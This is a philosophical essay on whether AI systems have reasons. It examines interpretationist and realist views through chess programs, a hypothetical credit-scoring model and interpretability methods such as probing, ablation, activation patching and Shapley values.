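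In 1971 Dennett thought the predictions would be the same whether people spoke of such computers' "beliefs" or "belief-analogues", and he did not claim that the computers really had beliefs. Ten years later he held that any system whose behaviour the strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". He argues that people can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it then works is an objective fact, so belief does not depend only on the observer. He imagines Martians who can use physics alone to predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares. They would still miss a real pattern if they failed to see that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

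Dennett's strategy of predicting behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires needs a restriction, because otherwise it would apply even to a lectern. We could predict that a lectern will stay where it is by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew that it would stay put and made up the belief and desire to fit. He requires an ascription to give us predictive power that we didn't have before.

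Interpretationism also allows for error, which Othello's case seemed to require. Suppose we train someone to press the button under the longer of two pictures and then show her the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make equal lines look unequal. We can predict her choice from how long the lines seem to her, but not from their actual lengths. Similarly, if a chess network moves its king away from an attack that doesn't exist, an interpretationist can ascribe to it a false belief that the attack exists, provided that this also helps to predict its later moves.

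### Three aims for one queen

Suppose a chess program is playing White. Both sides advance the king's pawn two squares, and White then moves its queen to h5, where it attacks Black's pawns on e5 and f7. Only Black's king defends the f7 pawn. At least three aims would make sense of the move: winning the pawn on e5, giving checkmate on f7, or just having the queen out early.

Black defends the e5 pawn with a knight. If White wants that pawn, it should attack it again, most naturally by moving a knight to f3. If White wants checkmate, it should move its bishop to c4, which threatens mate on the next move. The third aim doesn't predict anything here, because the queen is already out. White moves the bishop to c4, so it now looks less likely that White wants the pawn.

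Black replies by moving a pawn to g6, where it attacks the queen and blocks its path to f7. The queen has five safe squares, including the one it started on. If White only wants its queen out, any of the other four will do, so the probability of f3 is about 0.25. But f3 is the only one from which the queen threatens mate again, so if White is aiming for mate, the probability of f3 might be 0.9. If White plays the queen to f3, the odds shift towards the mating aim by a factor of 0.9/0.25, or 3.6. Someone who had thought the two aims equally likely should now give the mating aim a probability of about 78 per cent.

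The program could have both aims. To distinguish them, a researcher could start it from positions in which no attack on f7 can succeed. The third aim, unlike the mating aim, predicts that the queen will still come out early and get into trouble.

### A goal that nobody can find inside

The third aim comes from a story Dennett tells. The designer of a chess program criticised a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." This was useful to know because opponents could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. But the program had no explicit representation, at any level, that meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

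Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, quotes the story and describes several ways it could come about. In one, the program might have a general rule to bring out its highest-rated piece in certain circumstances, which usually arise early, when that piece is the queen. During the game, it would then construct the goal of moving the queen, although that goal was not written in the program. Cummins finds this case boring and assumes Dennett meant something else. But this case matters for neural networks, because a goal that is hard to see in the weights might still show up in the hidden states during play.

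In Cummins's other cases, no such goal ever appears. The program might consider its least valuable pieces first and turn to the queen only if it finds no good move with them. If its scoring favours aggressive moves, which are rare in the opening, it will reach the queen too soon. Or it might have poor tactics for controlling the centre, which good opponents exploit by drawing the queen out. In that case, Cummins says, the goal is the opponent's. Or the program might contain the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen" and carry it out without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when pulled.

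Cummins denies that the program in this last case believes it should move its queen early. He thinks a belief must be available as a premise in reasoning and open to revision in light of evidence. The program's record of where the pieces stand may meet these conditions, but its instruction does not.

Dennett can accept the engineering without accepting the conclusion. He distinguishes the empirical claim that ascribing beliefs and desires picks out a real pattern in behaviour from the empirical claim that a matching pattern inside the system, with a separate state for each belief, produces the behaviour. He considers the first beyond doubt for people and thinks some version of the second is probably true, but says that we can doubt the second without doubting the first. If he is right, a researcher who searches a network's hidden states for "get the queen out early" and finds nothing has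 not refuted the designer, and the designer's success at predicting the queen's moves would not show that such a state exists.

Smith (2024), in *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, applies this idea to current research on neural networks. Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, accepts that networks represent many things explicitly, as directions in the space of their hidden states. He doubts that they explicitly represent everything they have learned. A network may follow the rule for how knights move in chess without having a state that stands for the rule. A network must follow some rules like this, because if it looked up every rule, it would also need a rule for looking them up.

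Smith's example is AlphaZero choosing move A over move B after a search 200 moves deep. A researcher might find a state that marks A as the choice, but Smith thinks the reasons may not be represented in any part smaller than the whole system. This seems slightly overstated for AlphaZero, whose search program records the moves it has tried and how well each turned out. That record would be far too long to read, but it would contain the replies that made B look worse. His point is more persuasive for a network that picks its move without a separate search, because there may be no such record.

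A researcher who finds a hidden state in the network and labels it "the king is in danger" still has to explain what the rest of the network does with it. Dennett says that anyone who calls an inner event a "message" has taken out a loan of intelligence, because something has to read the message. The theorist repays the loan by describing a mechanism that does the reading without understanding anything.

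### Can a credit model distrust anything?

Suppose a loan officer says that SmartCredit "distrusts short credit histories". We can test this against rival descriptions, as in the chess game. One rival is that the model marks down young people, who tend to have short histories. To help tell these descriptions apart, we could compare the scores of a 45-year-old who has just moved to the country and a 24-year-old who has had a credit card for six years, with their files otherwise alike. The officer's description predicts a lower score for the newcomer, while the rival predicts a lower score for the 24-year-old.

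Another rival explanation is that the model takes points off for a short history. Say that the average score is 600, and that, taken at face value, a spotless record would get 700 and a bad one 500. If the model treats short histories as less reliable, they should move the score less in either direction. For instance, a record of n years might get a weight of n/(n + 4). After one year the weight is 1/5, so a spotless record gets 620 and a bad one gets 580. After 12 years the weight is 3/4, and the scores are 675 and 525. A flat deduction of 50 points for a short history would instead give one-year records 650 and 450, and leave 12-year records at 700 and 500. So an applicant with one bad year should score higher than one with 12 bad years if the model treats short histories as less reliable, and lower if it applies a flat deduction.

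Even if the model passes both tests, the word "distrusts" may add nothing, because anyone who knows the formula can predict the scores without it. Dennett raises a similar problem about thermostats. The device that we might say believes the room is too cold could also control the water level in a tank, so its state is only loosely connected with rooms or heat. A website could likewise use the weighting formula to rank restaurants, so that a place with one glowing review doesn't come top. Dennett thinks that content becomes more specific as a system gains more ways of detecting and responding to what is going on, and that there is no sharp line between thermostats and people. By this measure, SmartCredit is close to the thermostat.

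Some philosophers would not count it at all. Queloz's *Beyond Interpretability and Explainability* discusses the holist view that nobody can have just one thought. On this view, a robot that could only say "The cat is on the mat" whenever it saw a cat on a mat would not be thinking even that. To distrust a short history, SmartCredit would have to grasp some of what follows from a record being unreliable, such as that more evidence would help. It can't ask for more evidence, because it can only return a number. Queloz contrasts the holists with Jerry Fodor, who thought that links between thoughts were only an empirical matter. Fodor held that a mind could in principle grasp that Mary loves John without being able to grasp that John loves Mary, but that there seem to be no such minds.

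In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) distinguish pure interpretationism, on which a system has certain beliefs if we can interpret it as having them, from versions that add conditions. They read Dennett as adding that the interpretation must explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. SmartCredit probably fails this condition. They think a simulated character in an experiment by Park and colleagues does much better. The character was a language model connected to a memory and a planning program, and its initial description included the goal of giving a Valentine's Day party. It invited everyone in a simulated town and asked them what they would like to do. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini observe that without the goal, little would connect these conversations. But the goal was written in the character's files, so this case doesn't show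 whether the interpretation would be enough by itself.

### Two reasons for the same move

When White's queen moved to f3, it escaped a pawn's attack and threatened mate. Either would have been a good reason for the move. In his 1963 paper *Actions, Reasons, and Causes*, Donald Davidson argued that the reason someone acts on is the one that caused the action. His argument is a problem for anyone who explains actions just by showing that they make sense, because both reasons make sense of the queen's move.

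Interpretationists can often tell the two reasons apart by looking at other positions. They can check whether the queen still moves when the pawn attacks it but no mate is possible, and whether it still goes to f3 when mate is possible but nothing attacks it. These tests show how much each consideration generally affects the program's moves, but may not show which one led to this move.

Suppose the program has one routine for rescuing pieces and another for finding mating threats, and it waits for each to suggest a move. If the suggestions are the same, the program plays the one that arrived first and deletes the other. If they differ, a third routine compares them and chooses. The order in which the first two routines finish therefore never affects which move the program plays. Nobody could tell from any set of games which routine produced the move to f3, but they could tell from a log of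 the program's running.

Dennett allows that two interpretations of a system may be equally good and better than any others. An interpretationist could say that the program moved its queen for both reasons, and that which routine finished first is an implementation detail. This is fairly plausible for the chess program. In Lucie's case, giving both reasons might even be the most useful explanation. If her debts and her short history would each have been enough to keep her score at 550, she needs to know that paying off the debts won't help by itself, and it hardly matters which check ran first.

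This view is harder to accept about people. Someone who visits a rich aunt may be fond of her and also want to inherit, and we think it matters which motive led to the visit, even if either would have been enough. Davidson was an interpretationist about belief and meaning, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote him alongside Dennett. The two views are compatible, since interpretation could determine which reasons an agent has and causation could determine which of them it acted on. Anyone who combines them has to look inside the program whenever its behaviour fits two reasons equally well.

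### The machine that looks everything up

In his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block objected that good behaviour might have nothing like reasoning behind it. He imagined a machine that passes for a person in typed conversation. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation of a certain length. At each turn, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins the same way as the current one and types its next line. It could discuss politics or console a friend, but Block thought it had no intelligence of its own, only that of its programmers.

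Some chess programs are real machines of this kind. Programmers have built tables that cover endgames with up to seven pieces by working backwards from every possible checkmate. A program with such a table looks up the position and plays the listed move. It never misses a win, though some wins take more than 500 moves, and many of those moves make little sense to strong players. From the intentional stance, we can predict that the program will eventually give checkmate, but we often can't predict its next move. If it has a reason for the move, the reason seems to lie in the calculation that built the table.

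Interpretationists usually reply that nobody could build a table for anything as rich as a conversation. Even chess has about 10^44 legal positions. Dennett notes that a small increase in what a system must handle can greatly increase the complexity of its design, and he infers that the brain must have some compact and extendable way of representing things. So if a system copes well with a huge range of situations, it almost certainly isn't a table. This is a good argument, but it treats behaviour as evidence of what is inside. Block could accept it and still say that intelligence depends on what is inside, and that his machine would lack intelligence even if someone built it.

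Dennett's discussion of changed environments suggests another reply. A system with rich connections to the world will notice changes in its surroundings and adjust. We could widen the board by two files or forbid castling and see whether the program still plays sensibly. An ordinary table would have no entry for the new positions. A neural network might also fail this test, especially if its inputs only fit a standard board, but we would learn something from the failure about how general its aims were. Block can always imagine a larger table that includes the altered games, so testing under new conditions only rules out tables that anyone is likely to build. It doesn't answer his question about a table that nobody could build.

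The practical replies are much weaker for credit scoring. A model that takes six answers, with five options for each, can receive only 15,625 possible files, so a bank could store all the scores in a spreadsheet and discard the model. The spreadsheet would "distrust" short credit histories exactly as much as the model did.

### Whether machines should meet a stricter standard

Dennett's theory has influenced a debate about what people like Lucie are entitled to know. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and three colleagues argue that critics of algorithms apply a double standard. They review evidence that human decisions are often opaque too, and worry that regulators will expect more transparency from machines than people could provide. We justify people's actions by citing their beliefs and aims, not by examining their neurons. Zerilli and his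 colleagues think justifications of algorithmic decisions should take the same form, rather than describe the system's architecture.

Dennett had made a related point about chess in MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games*. He observed that nobody, least of all Garry Kasparov, knows how Kasparov's brain finds its moves. Saying that Kasparov uses intuition means only that he can't tell how the good moves come to him. Dennett argued that people therefore have no evidence yet for their confidence that Kasparov plays in an entirely different way from Deep Blue.

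Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend the double standard in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making*. They argue that algorithms should be more transparent than people in two kinds of situation, and they discuss what this means for automated transport. Dennett's own account helps to show why such situations might exist. Predictions from the intentional stance assume that the system is well designed, so they can't anticipate design flaws and are least reliable when something has gone wrong, which is often when people want an explanation. If a self-driving car fails to stop because someone has put tape on a sign, a list of its sensible beliefs and aims won't do much to explain the failure.

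A flaw in SmartCredit can also affect every applicant, whereas a flaw in one loan officer's judgment affects only the people she sees. Rerunning a model with altered files, or recording its hidden states, is also far easier than doing anything comparable with a brain. Zerilli and his colleagues are right that a printout of the weights would be no use to Lucie. But even if the bank gives her a simple explanation in terms of beliefs and aims, it may still have to check that explanation against the model, which it could not do for an officer.

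### Which questions an interpretationist would ask

Interpretationists care more about dependence than about the other four claims about a factor. They learn a system's aims by varying the position or the file and seeing what changes, and they can learn very little from a single output. They also think it is worth asking whether a factor was the system's reason, but they use the same evidence to answer. They take the reason to be whichever consideration appears in the interpretation that best predicts what the system does across many cases.

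Encoding matters much less to interpretationists, because a probe can neither prove nor refute a claim about a pattern in behaviour. Use is a question for the design stance. Engineers need to answer it to repair the model, but an interpretationist can say what the model's reasons are without answering it. Dennett holds that we try to interpret some of a system's inner states as representations only after we find that the intentional strategy works on the system. He says that only a state's role in regulating behaviour can make it a representation.

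By that test, a researcher can't find out what a state represents without finding out what it does. So even an interpretationist has to ask how a system uses its hidden states in order to say what they represent.

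## The view that reasons are internal states with content

Realists take reasons to be internal states with content, so they start with what a model's hidden states represent and how the model uses them. On their view, Lucie's debts were SmartCredit's reason for giving her a score of 550 only if some hidden state represented the debts and lowered the score. If there was no such state, the debts may still explain the score without being the network's reason for it.

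Training shaped the hidden state in SmartCredit to rise with an applicant's debts and lower the score. If the state is high for an applicant who owes nothing, he scores badly, as Lucie did. A list of activations would explain the two scores separately. If the state represents heavy debt, we can explain both scores in the same way and add that the network represented Lucie's debts correctly and his incorrectly. We explain what Othello did in the same way, since his false belief would have had the same effect if it had been true.

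Realists can also say that Lucie and Omar got the same score for different reasons, as long as different states lowered their scores.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, compares this project with an older one about people. In the 1970s, Donald Davidson wanted to work out a person's beliefs, desires and meanings from behaviour alone. David Lewis replied in 1974 that the interpreter could use every physical fact about the person, though he admitted that nobody has all those facts in real life. Researchers do have nearly all the corresponding facts about a neural network, including its weights, its activations and what it would do with any other input.

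### Reading debts off two numbers

A toy version of SmartCredit can show how researchers look for such a state. It has two hidden units, with activations a and b. Heavy debts add 3 to a and 1 to b, and a short credit history adds 1 to a and 3 to b. The score is 710 − 30a − 10b.

| Applicant | a | b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 0 | 0 | 710 |
| Heavy debts | 3 | 1 | 610 |
| Short history | 1 | 3 | 650 |
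| Both (Lucie) | 4 | 4 | 550 |

Both units respond to both factors, so neither is a debt unit, but debts always shift the pair of numbers in the same direction, by 3 and 1. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) gives a similar example with words. If the vector for "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and the vector for "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], then the hidden state for "dogs jump" is their sum, [2.6, 1.5]. Many researchers think real networks store concepts as directions like these, a view called the linear representation hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) counts it among the core hypotheses of interpretability and warns that nobody has rigorously proved them. Researchers often call such a direction a "feature", although *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that they also use the word for several other kinds of internal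 unit.

A researcher who doesn't know the rules of the toy network can train a probe. She collects the hidden states of past applicants and labels each one by whether the applicant owed a lot. The probe multiplies a and b each by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. Training adjusts the weights until the probe makes few mistakes. It might produce 3a − b, which is 8 for both kinds of debtor and 0 for everyone else. She then tests the probe on new applicants. Its input is their hidden states, not their files, so it can succeed only if those states carry information about debts.

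Harding shows how to measure this information. Let Z be whether an applicant owes a lot and h the hidden state. The information that h carries about Z is H(Z) − H(Z | h), the uncertainty about Z before seeing h minus the uncertainty after. If half of all applicants owe a lot, the uncertainty before is 1 bit. A probe that always assigned the right answer a probability of 87 per cent would have an average penalty of 0.2 bits. The remaining uncertainty can't be greater than that penalty, so the hidden state would carry at least 0.8 bits about debts.

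A probe's success doesn't show that the network uses the information, or even that the probe has found the intended factor. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that a probe's performance depends on the probe and its data as well as on the network. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein discuss probes that other researchers had trained to tell from a language model's activations whether a sentence was true. The probes did well, but the sentences included "Paris is the capital of France" and nothing like "Paris is not the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, which showed that the probes had found something that correlated with truth only in sentences without "not".

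### Changing the state

The researcher can test whether the network uses the information by ablating it, which means removing it from the hidden state. She might first try deleting what the probe reads. For Lucie, this changes (4, 4) to (1.6, 4.8), where 3a − b is 0. The probe no longer detects any debts, and the score rises to 614. But a debt-free applicant with Lucie's history gets 650. The rest of the network reads 30a + 10b rather than 3a − b, so deleting what the probe reads removes only part of the effect. The researcher would conclude that Lucie's debts lower her score by 64 points, when they lower it by 100.

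A better method is to move every applicant's state to the midpoint between heavy debts and no debts. Lucie's state becomes (2.5, 3.5), and so does the state of the debt-free applicant with the same history. No probe could distinguish the two, and both score 600. Applicants with long histories all score 660, so a short history still lowers the score by 60 points. The intervention has removed the information about debts but kept the information about history.

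Harding requires both results. The ablation must reduce the information available to every successful probe that might plausibly read the state as the rest of the network does, and leave the state otherwise unchanged. She illustrates the second requirement with the sentence "The man with the children ___ at us", for which a language model correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". If the model uses the grammatical number of the nouns, removing that information should make the two verbs about equally likely. But the ablation could have the same effect by damaging the model's information about which noun is the subject.

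Patching replaces a state with one from another run. If the researcher replaced both of Lucie's activations with those of an applicant who had neither problem, the score would be 710. She would learn nothing about debts from this, because the score depends only on a and b, so it had to match the other applicant's. She learns more by replacing just the part that carries debts. Subtracting 3 and 1 from Lucie's state gives (1, 3) and a score of 650. She can also add 3 and 1 to the state of a solvent applicant with a short history, and his score falls from 650 to 550. The rest of the network now processes his application as if he owed as much as Lucie. This is roughly what Harding means by misrepresentation, in which a state leads the rest of the system to treat an input as having a property it lacks.

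Chalmers describes a similar experiment on a real network. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello, and a probe could detect from its activations whether a particular square, such as e4, held a black tile. When they changed the activations to the pattern for a white tile, the network produced moves that better suited a white tile. This is stronger evidence than damage from an ablation, because the content of the altered state predicted how the moves would change.

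Chalmers also discusses an experiment in which Meng and colleagues looked for the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris inside the language model GPT-J. They scrambled the activations for "The Eiffel Tower", so that the model no longer output "Paris", and then restored the original activations one part at a time. Restoring a middle layer had the largest effect, apart from the last step before the output. Researchers can edit that layer so that the model outputs "Rome" instead, and it then also outputs advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. But it does not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The edited state therefore works like a belief about the tower's location only for some purposes.

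Even a perfect result leaves some doubt about content. If nearly everyone in the bank's records who owed a lot had also borrowed within the past year, the direction (3, 1) might represent either heavy debt or recent borrowing, and every score above would be the same either way. The choice of direction can also be uncertain, because the features that current tools find are not the only way to divide up a network's activity, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) observes.

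### What the published criteria require

Four philosophical accounts give further conditions a state must meet. Nicholas Shea's is a general theory of representation, and Harding draws on it in an account of representation in language models. Herrmann and Levinstein ask when a language model has something like beliefs. Chalmers writes about propositional attitudes, such as believing that something is the case or wanting it to be.

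| Account | Information | Use | Error | Further requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harding | A probe can read the property off the state | Removing the information makes the system do its task worse | The state could misrepresent the property | None, but the researcher must specify a task |
| Shea | The state correlates with the property, and not by coincidence | The correlation helps to explain how the system succeeds | A state can be incorrect relative to the system's function | Learning or selection has stabilised the function |
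| Herrmann and Levinstein | Accuracy: the state is mostly right about settled facts | The model relies on it as one relies on a belief | Follows from representing truth at all | Coherence and uniformity |
| Chalmers | One of two main guides to content | The other main guide | A test of a theory, not a guide to content | The kind of attitude must be identified |

They agree that carrying information about something isn't enough to represent it. If a state responds to exposed kings and to certain bishops, we can't tell from this alone whether its responses to the bishops are mistakes. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, trace this problem to the philosopher Jerry Fodor. He also pointed out that the brain state you have when you see a dog correlates with the light reflected from the dog and the image on your retina, so it's unclear why it should represent the dog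 rather than either of those.

Shea answers that a state's content depends on what explains the system's success. Training stabilised SmartCredit's ability to separate good borrowers from bad ones. If the direction (3, 1) helped with this because people with heavy debts default, and recent borrowing by itself makes no difference, then the direction represents heavy debt. Realists can use this test to decide between the two contents, but they need records of people who have heavy debts without recent borrowing, or the reverse.

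It also takes the network's past into account, so a realist can accept much of externalism. But according to Landau and Keren, Shea thinks an accidental duplicate of a person would have no settled content until it began to learn from its successes and failures. A network with frozen weights doesn't learn in this way. If a bank kept the network because its scores worked, that might be a kind of selection, but it would happen outside the network.

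Harding's use criterion has a drawback for people like Lucie. A state might register her postcode, lower her score and make SmartCredit slightly less accurate. Removing it would improve the network's performance, so by Harding's test the network doesn't use the postcode for its task, even though the postcode lowered her score. When we're looking for reasons, it makes more sense to ask whether removing the state changes the score, for better or worse.

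Like *Representation in large language models*, Herrmann and Levinstein don't use a separate criterion for error. They think it is redundant in their case, because any state that marks sentences as true could mark a false one as true. The dispute seems to be about whether researchers must test for error separately, not whether representations can be wrong.

There is still no agreed concept of representation. Landau and Keren say that in machine learning, a representation is usually any internal encoding that a model can work with. They accept this usage for engineering but object when researchers use it to support larger claims. They mainly criticize the hypothesis that large models are converging on a single representation of reality, which rests on evidence that different models treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. Landau and Keren reply that two models could match in this way without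 either representing anything in particular. They cite a 2026 paper in which Gröger and colleagues found that much of the match disappeared after they corrected for chance correlations, which become more numerous as models grow.

Baker and colleagues, by contrast, think that different projects need different concepts of representation, so a concept that requires actual use is not necessarily more correct than one that requires only information. They say that even they may not agree on one. But information alone can't account for error. Someone who puts on glasses that reverse left and right will reach left for things on her right. Her visual system misrepresents where they are, yet it carries just as much information as before. A realist needs reasons that can be mistaken, and only the more demanding concepts allow for that.

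### Beliefs, goals and suppositions

Herrmann and Levinstein's extra requirements concern beliefs. Coherence means a method for reading a model's beliefs should give matching results for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", and opposite results for a sentence and its negation. It should also work on combinations of sentences. Uniformity means the same method should work on any subject, such as cities or numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against uniformity from Marks and Tegmark, who found that the direction for truth in a model's activations seemed to differ even between positive and negative sentences about cities.

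They admit that testing whether a model uses an internal state is harder for beliefs than for grammar. If we changed a model's representation of a noun from plural to singular, we would know which verb form to expect next. But a liar and an honest speaker can both use the same true belief and say different things. We therefore need to know what a model is trying to do before we can predict how changing its beliefs will affect its output.

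SmartCredit could hardly meet these requirements, because it has no sentences to negate or combine. If only beliefs can be reasons, it has no reasons. Chalmers prefers a less demanding notion, "generalized" propositional attitudes, which need not involve a mind. He thinks even a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70.

We still need to know which attitude a state involves. Chalmers notes that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a system, it may be representing that it should kill humans or that it shouldn't. A system that represents a group of people as often being refused loans may believe this or have it as a goal. A chess network might have a state that represents an exposed king. The network might be representing the king as exposed now, or it might be evaluating a position that would arise if it gave up a knight. If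 the king on the board were safe, the network would be mistaken only in the first case.

Chalmers proposes that researchers build "thought logging" systems, which would record an AI system's attitudes over time. His sample log for a chess program has four entries: the goal of winning, a judgment with 80 per cent confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and the move. An extension called reason logging would link an earlier attitude to a later one whenever the first played a substantial role in forming the second. The links would also have to show the direction of each influence. For example, Lucie's ten years in the same job played a substantial role in her score, but they raised it.

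Nobody can build such a log yet. Chalmers says there are no broad and reliable techniques, and he expects the work to take decades. Most probes test for one proposition that the researcher chose in advance, so they would miss an unexpected reason. Feng and colleagues have gone a little further. In a language model that had read about a few people, one probe detected names, another detected countries, and a third matched each name to its country. Together, the probes could recover the fact that Greg lives in Italy, though none was built for that specific fact. But they could recover only the kinds of fact that the researchers had planned for.

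### A neuron as a reason

In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, the philosophers Levin Hornischer and Hannes Leitgeb treat a neuron as a reason, much as black clouds are a reason to expect rain. They run a network on a set of cases, such as labelled images, and record the neuron's activation x on each one. They also give each case a starting probability, usually the same for all. Next they multiply the probability of each case by eˣ and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. This makes the cases in which the neuron was more active more probable. For a proposition A, such as "the image shows a 3":

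new probability of A = (sum of eˣ × old probability over the cases where A is true) ÷ (the same sum over all cases)

strength for A = ½ ln (new odds of A ÷ old odds of A)

For example, one of four images shows a 3, and the neuron's activation is 2 on that image and 0 on the other three. The old odds of a 3 are 1 to 3. Since e² is about 7.39, the new odds are 7.39 to 3, or 7.39 times as high. Half the natural logarithm of 7.39 is 1, so the neuron favours "this is a 3" with a strength of 1. A negative strength would mean it counted against a 3.

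Hornischer and Leitgeb applied the method to LeNet, a small network that they trained to recognise handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy. One neuron favoured "this is a 3" with a strength of 2.36, which means that it multiplies the odds of a 3 by about 112 (the exponential of twice the strength). If one image in ten shows a 3, the odds rise from 1:9 to about 12.5:1, and the probability from 10 per cent to about 93 per cent.

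The neuron's strength of 2.36 doesn't show that the neuron is the network's reason for calling a particular image a 3, because the strength depends on the neuron's activations over the whole sample of 1,024 images. The neuron might be inactive for a badly written 3 that the network recognises by other means, and its strength would still be 2.36. Similarly, black clouds are a reason to expect rain even if a forecaster looked only at the radar.

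The method also faces Fodor's problem. Suppose a set of 16 images includes four 3s and two oddly shaped 8s, and a neuron has an activation of 4 on those six images and 0 on the rest. The neuron favours "this is a 3" with a strength of about 0.85, but it favours "this is a 3 or an oddly shaped 8" with a strength of 2. If we take a neuron to represent whatever it favours most, its responses to the odd 8s are not mistakes. Hornischer and Leitgeb avoid this result in practice by testing sensible propositions such as "this is a 3", but then the researcher decides what counts as a mistake.

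They did test whether the neurons affect the output. For an image of a given digit, they took the 20 neurons in a hidden layer that counted most strongly against that digit and reset each one to its average activation minus three times its current activation. This always changed the network's answer for every digit except 1. In a harder test, they took images of other digits, reset the 20 neurons that most strongly favoured the chosen digit, and checked whether the network now answered with that digit. This worked about 60 per cent of the time for seven of the ten digits, not including 3.

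These results are good evidence that the strengths reflect something about what the neurons do. But each test changed 20 of the layer's 128 neurons at once, sometimes to extreme values. The easier test would set a neuron with an average activation of 1 and a current activation of 2 to −5, which the network might never produce by itself. To find out why the network classified a certain image as a 3, a researcher would have to start from the activations for that image and change them within their normal range.

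### A reason or just a working part

A critic can accept all this evidence and still deny that the network has reasons. The height of the float in a toilet cistern carries information about the water level, and the valve closes when the float is high because of that information. The float can also misrepresent the level, since if it sticks near the top, the valve stays closed when the tank is half empty. The float meets the three conditions that realists began with, but nobody thinks a cistern stops filling for a reason. The critic can ask why a hidden state in SmartCredit should be any different.

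People have parts like this too. Your inner ear signals how far you are tilting, and your body shifts its weight in response. After you spin round, the signal is wrong and you stagger. The signal explains the stagger, but it wasn't a consideration you acted on. Harding says she is concerned only with "subpersonal" representations, which belong to parts of a system rather than to the system as a whole. So her criteria alone can't show that a network has a motivating reason.

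Realists sometimes reply that human beliefs also depend on working parts, namely neurons. This is true, so being a working part doesn't stop something from being a reason. But it doesn't establish which working parts are reasons. Another option is to follow Chalmers on thermostats and say that the cistern has a very simple kind of reason. Lucie would then get an answer, but of a kind that also applies to a cistern.

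Realists have a more promising reply if they apply Cummins's test for beliefs and require a reason to work like a premise. The float only moves a valve, whereas a belief can combine with many other beliefs and goals to produce different actions. If you believe that the bridge is closed, you may take another road, warn a friend or stay at home. The Eiffel Tower experiment gives some evidence of this in a language model, because a single edit changed both the answer about the tower's location and the travel advice. The failure with "Rome has a tower called" is evidence against it. On this view, being a reason is a matter of degree, and experiments can help to determine how far a state qualifies.

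The critic may answer that even a premise needs someone to see that it supports the conclusion, whereas Quinn's man with the radios saw nothing in favour of turning them on. Realists can point out that SmartCredit lowers the score for heavy debts because, in training, they were good evidence of default, so the link is not arbitrary like the radio man's habit. But the training procedure, not SmartCredit, responded to that evidence. If debts stopped predicting default, SmartCredit would keep subtracting points for them until somebody retrained it. Realists who think that an agent must be able to reconsider its reasons should therefore say that SmartCredit has representations but no motivating reasons.

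Those who ask only for something like a premise can test for it. In the toy network, the debt direction only takes 100 points off the score, whatever else is in the file, so it is much like the float. A bank could train a larger network to produce scores, set credit limits and recommend repayment plans. If patching one state for heavy debt lowered the score, cut the limit and lengthened the plan, and the sizes of these effects differed between people with high and low incomes, the state would work much more like a premise.

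## When a credit model can be said to weigh a factor

Banks scored applicants long before they had neural networks, often with a linear scorecard, which awards points for each item on the form and adds them up. On a linear scorecard, "weigh" has a plain meaning. Here is one that uses a single item:

score = 600 + 40 × income

Income is measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely applicants' incomes vary, and the average is 0. Each extra standard deviation adds 40 points, whatever else is in the applicant's file. Lucie's income is −1.25, so she loses 50 points and scores 550. The bank also knows each applicant's postcode, but the scorecard doesn't use it.

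The scorecard gives income a weight of 40 for every applicant, but the 50 points Lucie lost depend on her own income. An applicant with an average income neither gains nor loses points for it. Lucie's loss is also measured against the average applicant. Compared with someone whose income is −2, she gained 30 points.

Most networks have no number like the 40. The model that treated short credit histories as less reliable took 20 points off for a bad payment record after one year and 75 after 12, so the deduction depends on the length of the record. In a network with hundreds of inputs, the effect of each may depend on all the others, so assigning each factor a single number requires a rule for dividing up the score.

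### Dividing up fifty points

The most popular rule comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a fair way for players to share what they win together. If the players join the group one at a time, each arrival changes what the group can win by an amount that may depend on who is already there. A player's Shapley value is the average change the player makes over all possible orders of arrival.

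Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, explain how researchers apply this to a model's output. The players are the factors, and a factor joins when its value becomes known. For M factors, the formula is

value of factor i = (1/M!) × the sum, over all M! orders, of v(S and i) − v(S)

Here S is the set of factors that come before i in a given order, and v(S) is the score we would expect if we knew only the factors in S. The values of all the factors add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score. For Lucie, that difference is −50.

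The difficulty is deciding what score to expect when some factors are unknown. The interventional method draws the unknown factors from the whole population, independently of the known ones. The observational method infers them from the known ones. Suppose the prosperity of Lucie's postcode is 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, and postcode prosperity has a correlation of 0.8 with income. Someone who knew only her postcode would then estimate her income at 0.8 × −1.5 = −1.2 standard deviations and expect a score of 552.

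| What we know about Lucie | Expected score, interventional | Expected score, observational |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 600 | 600 |
| Income only | 550 | 550 |
| Postcode only | 600 | 552 |
| Both | 550 | 550 |

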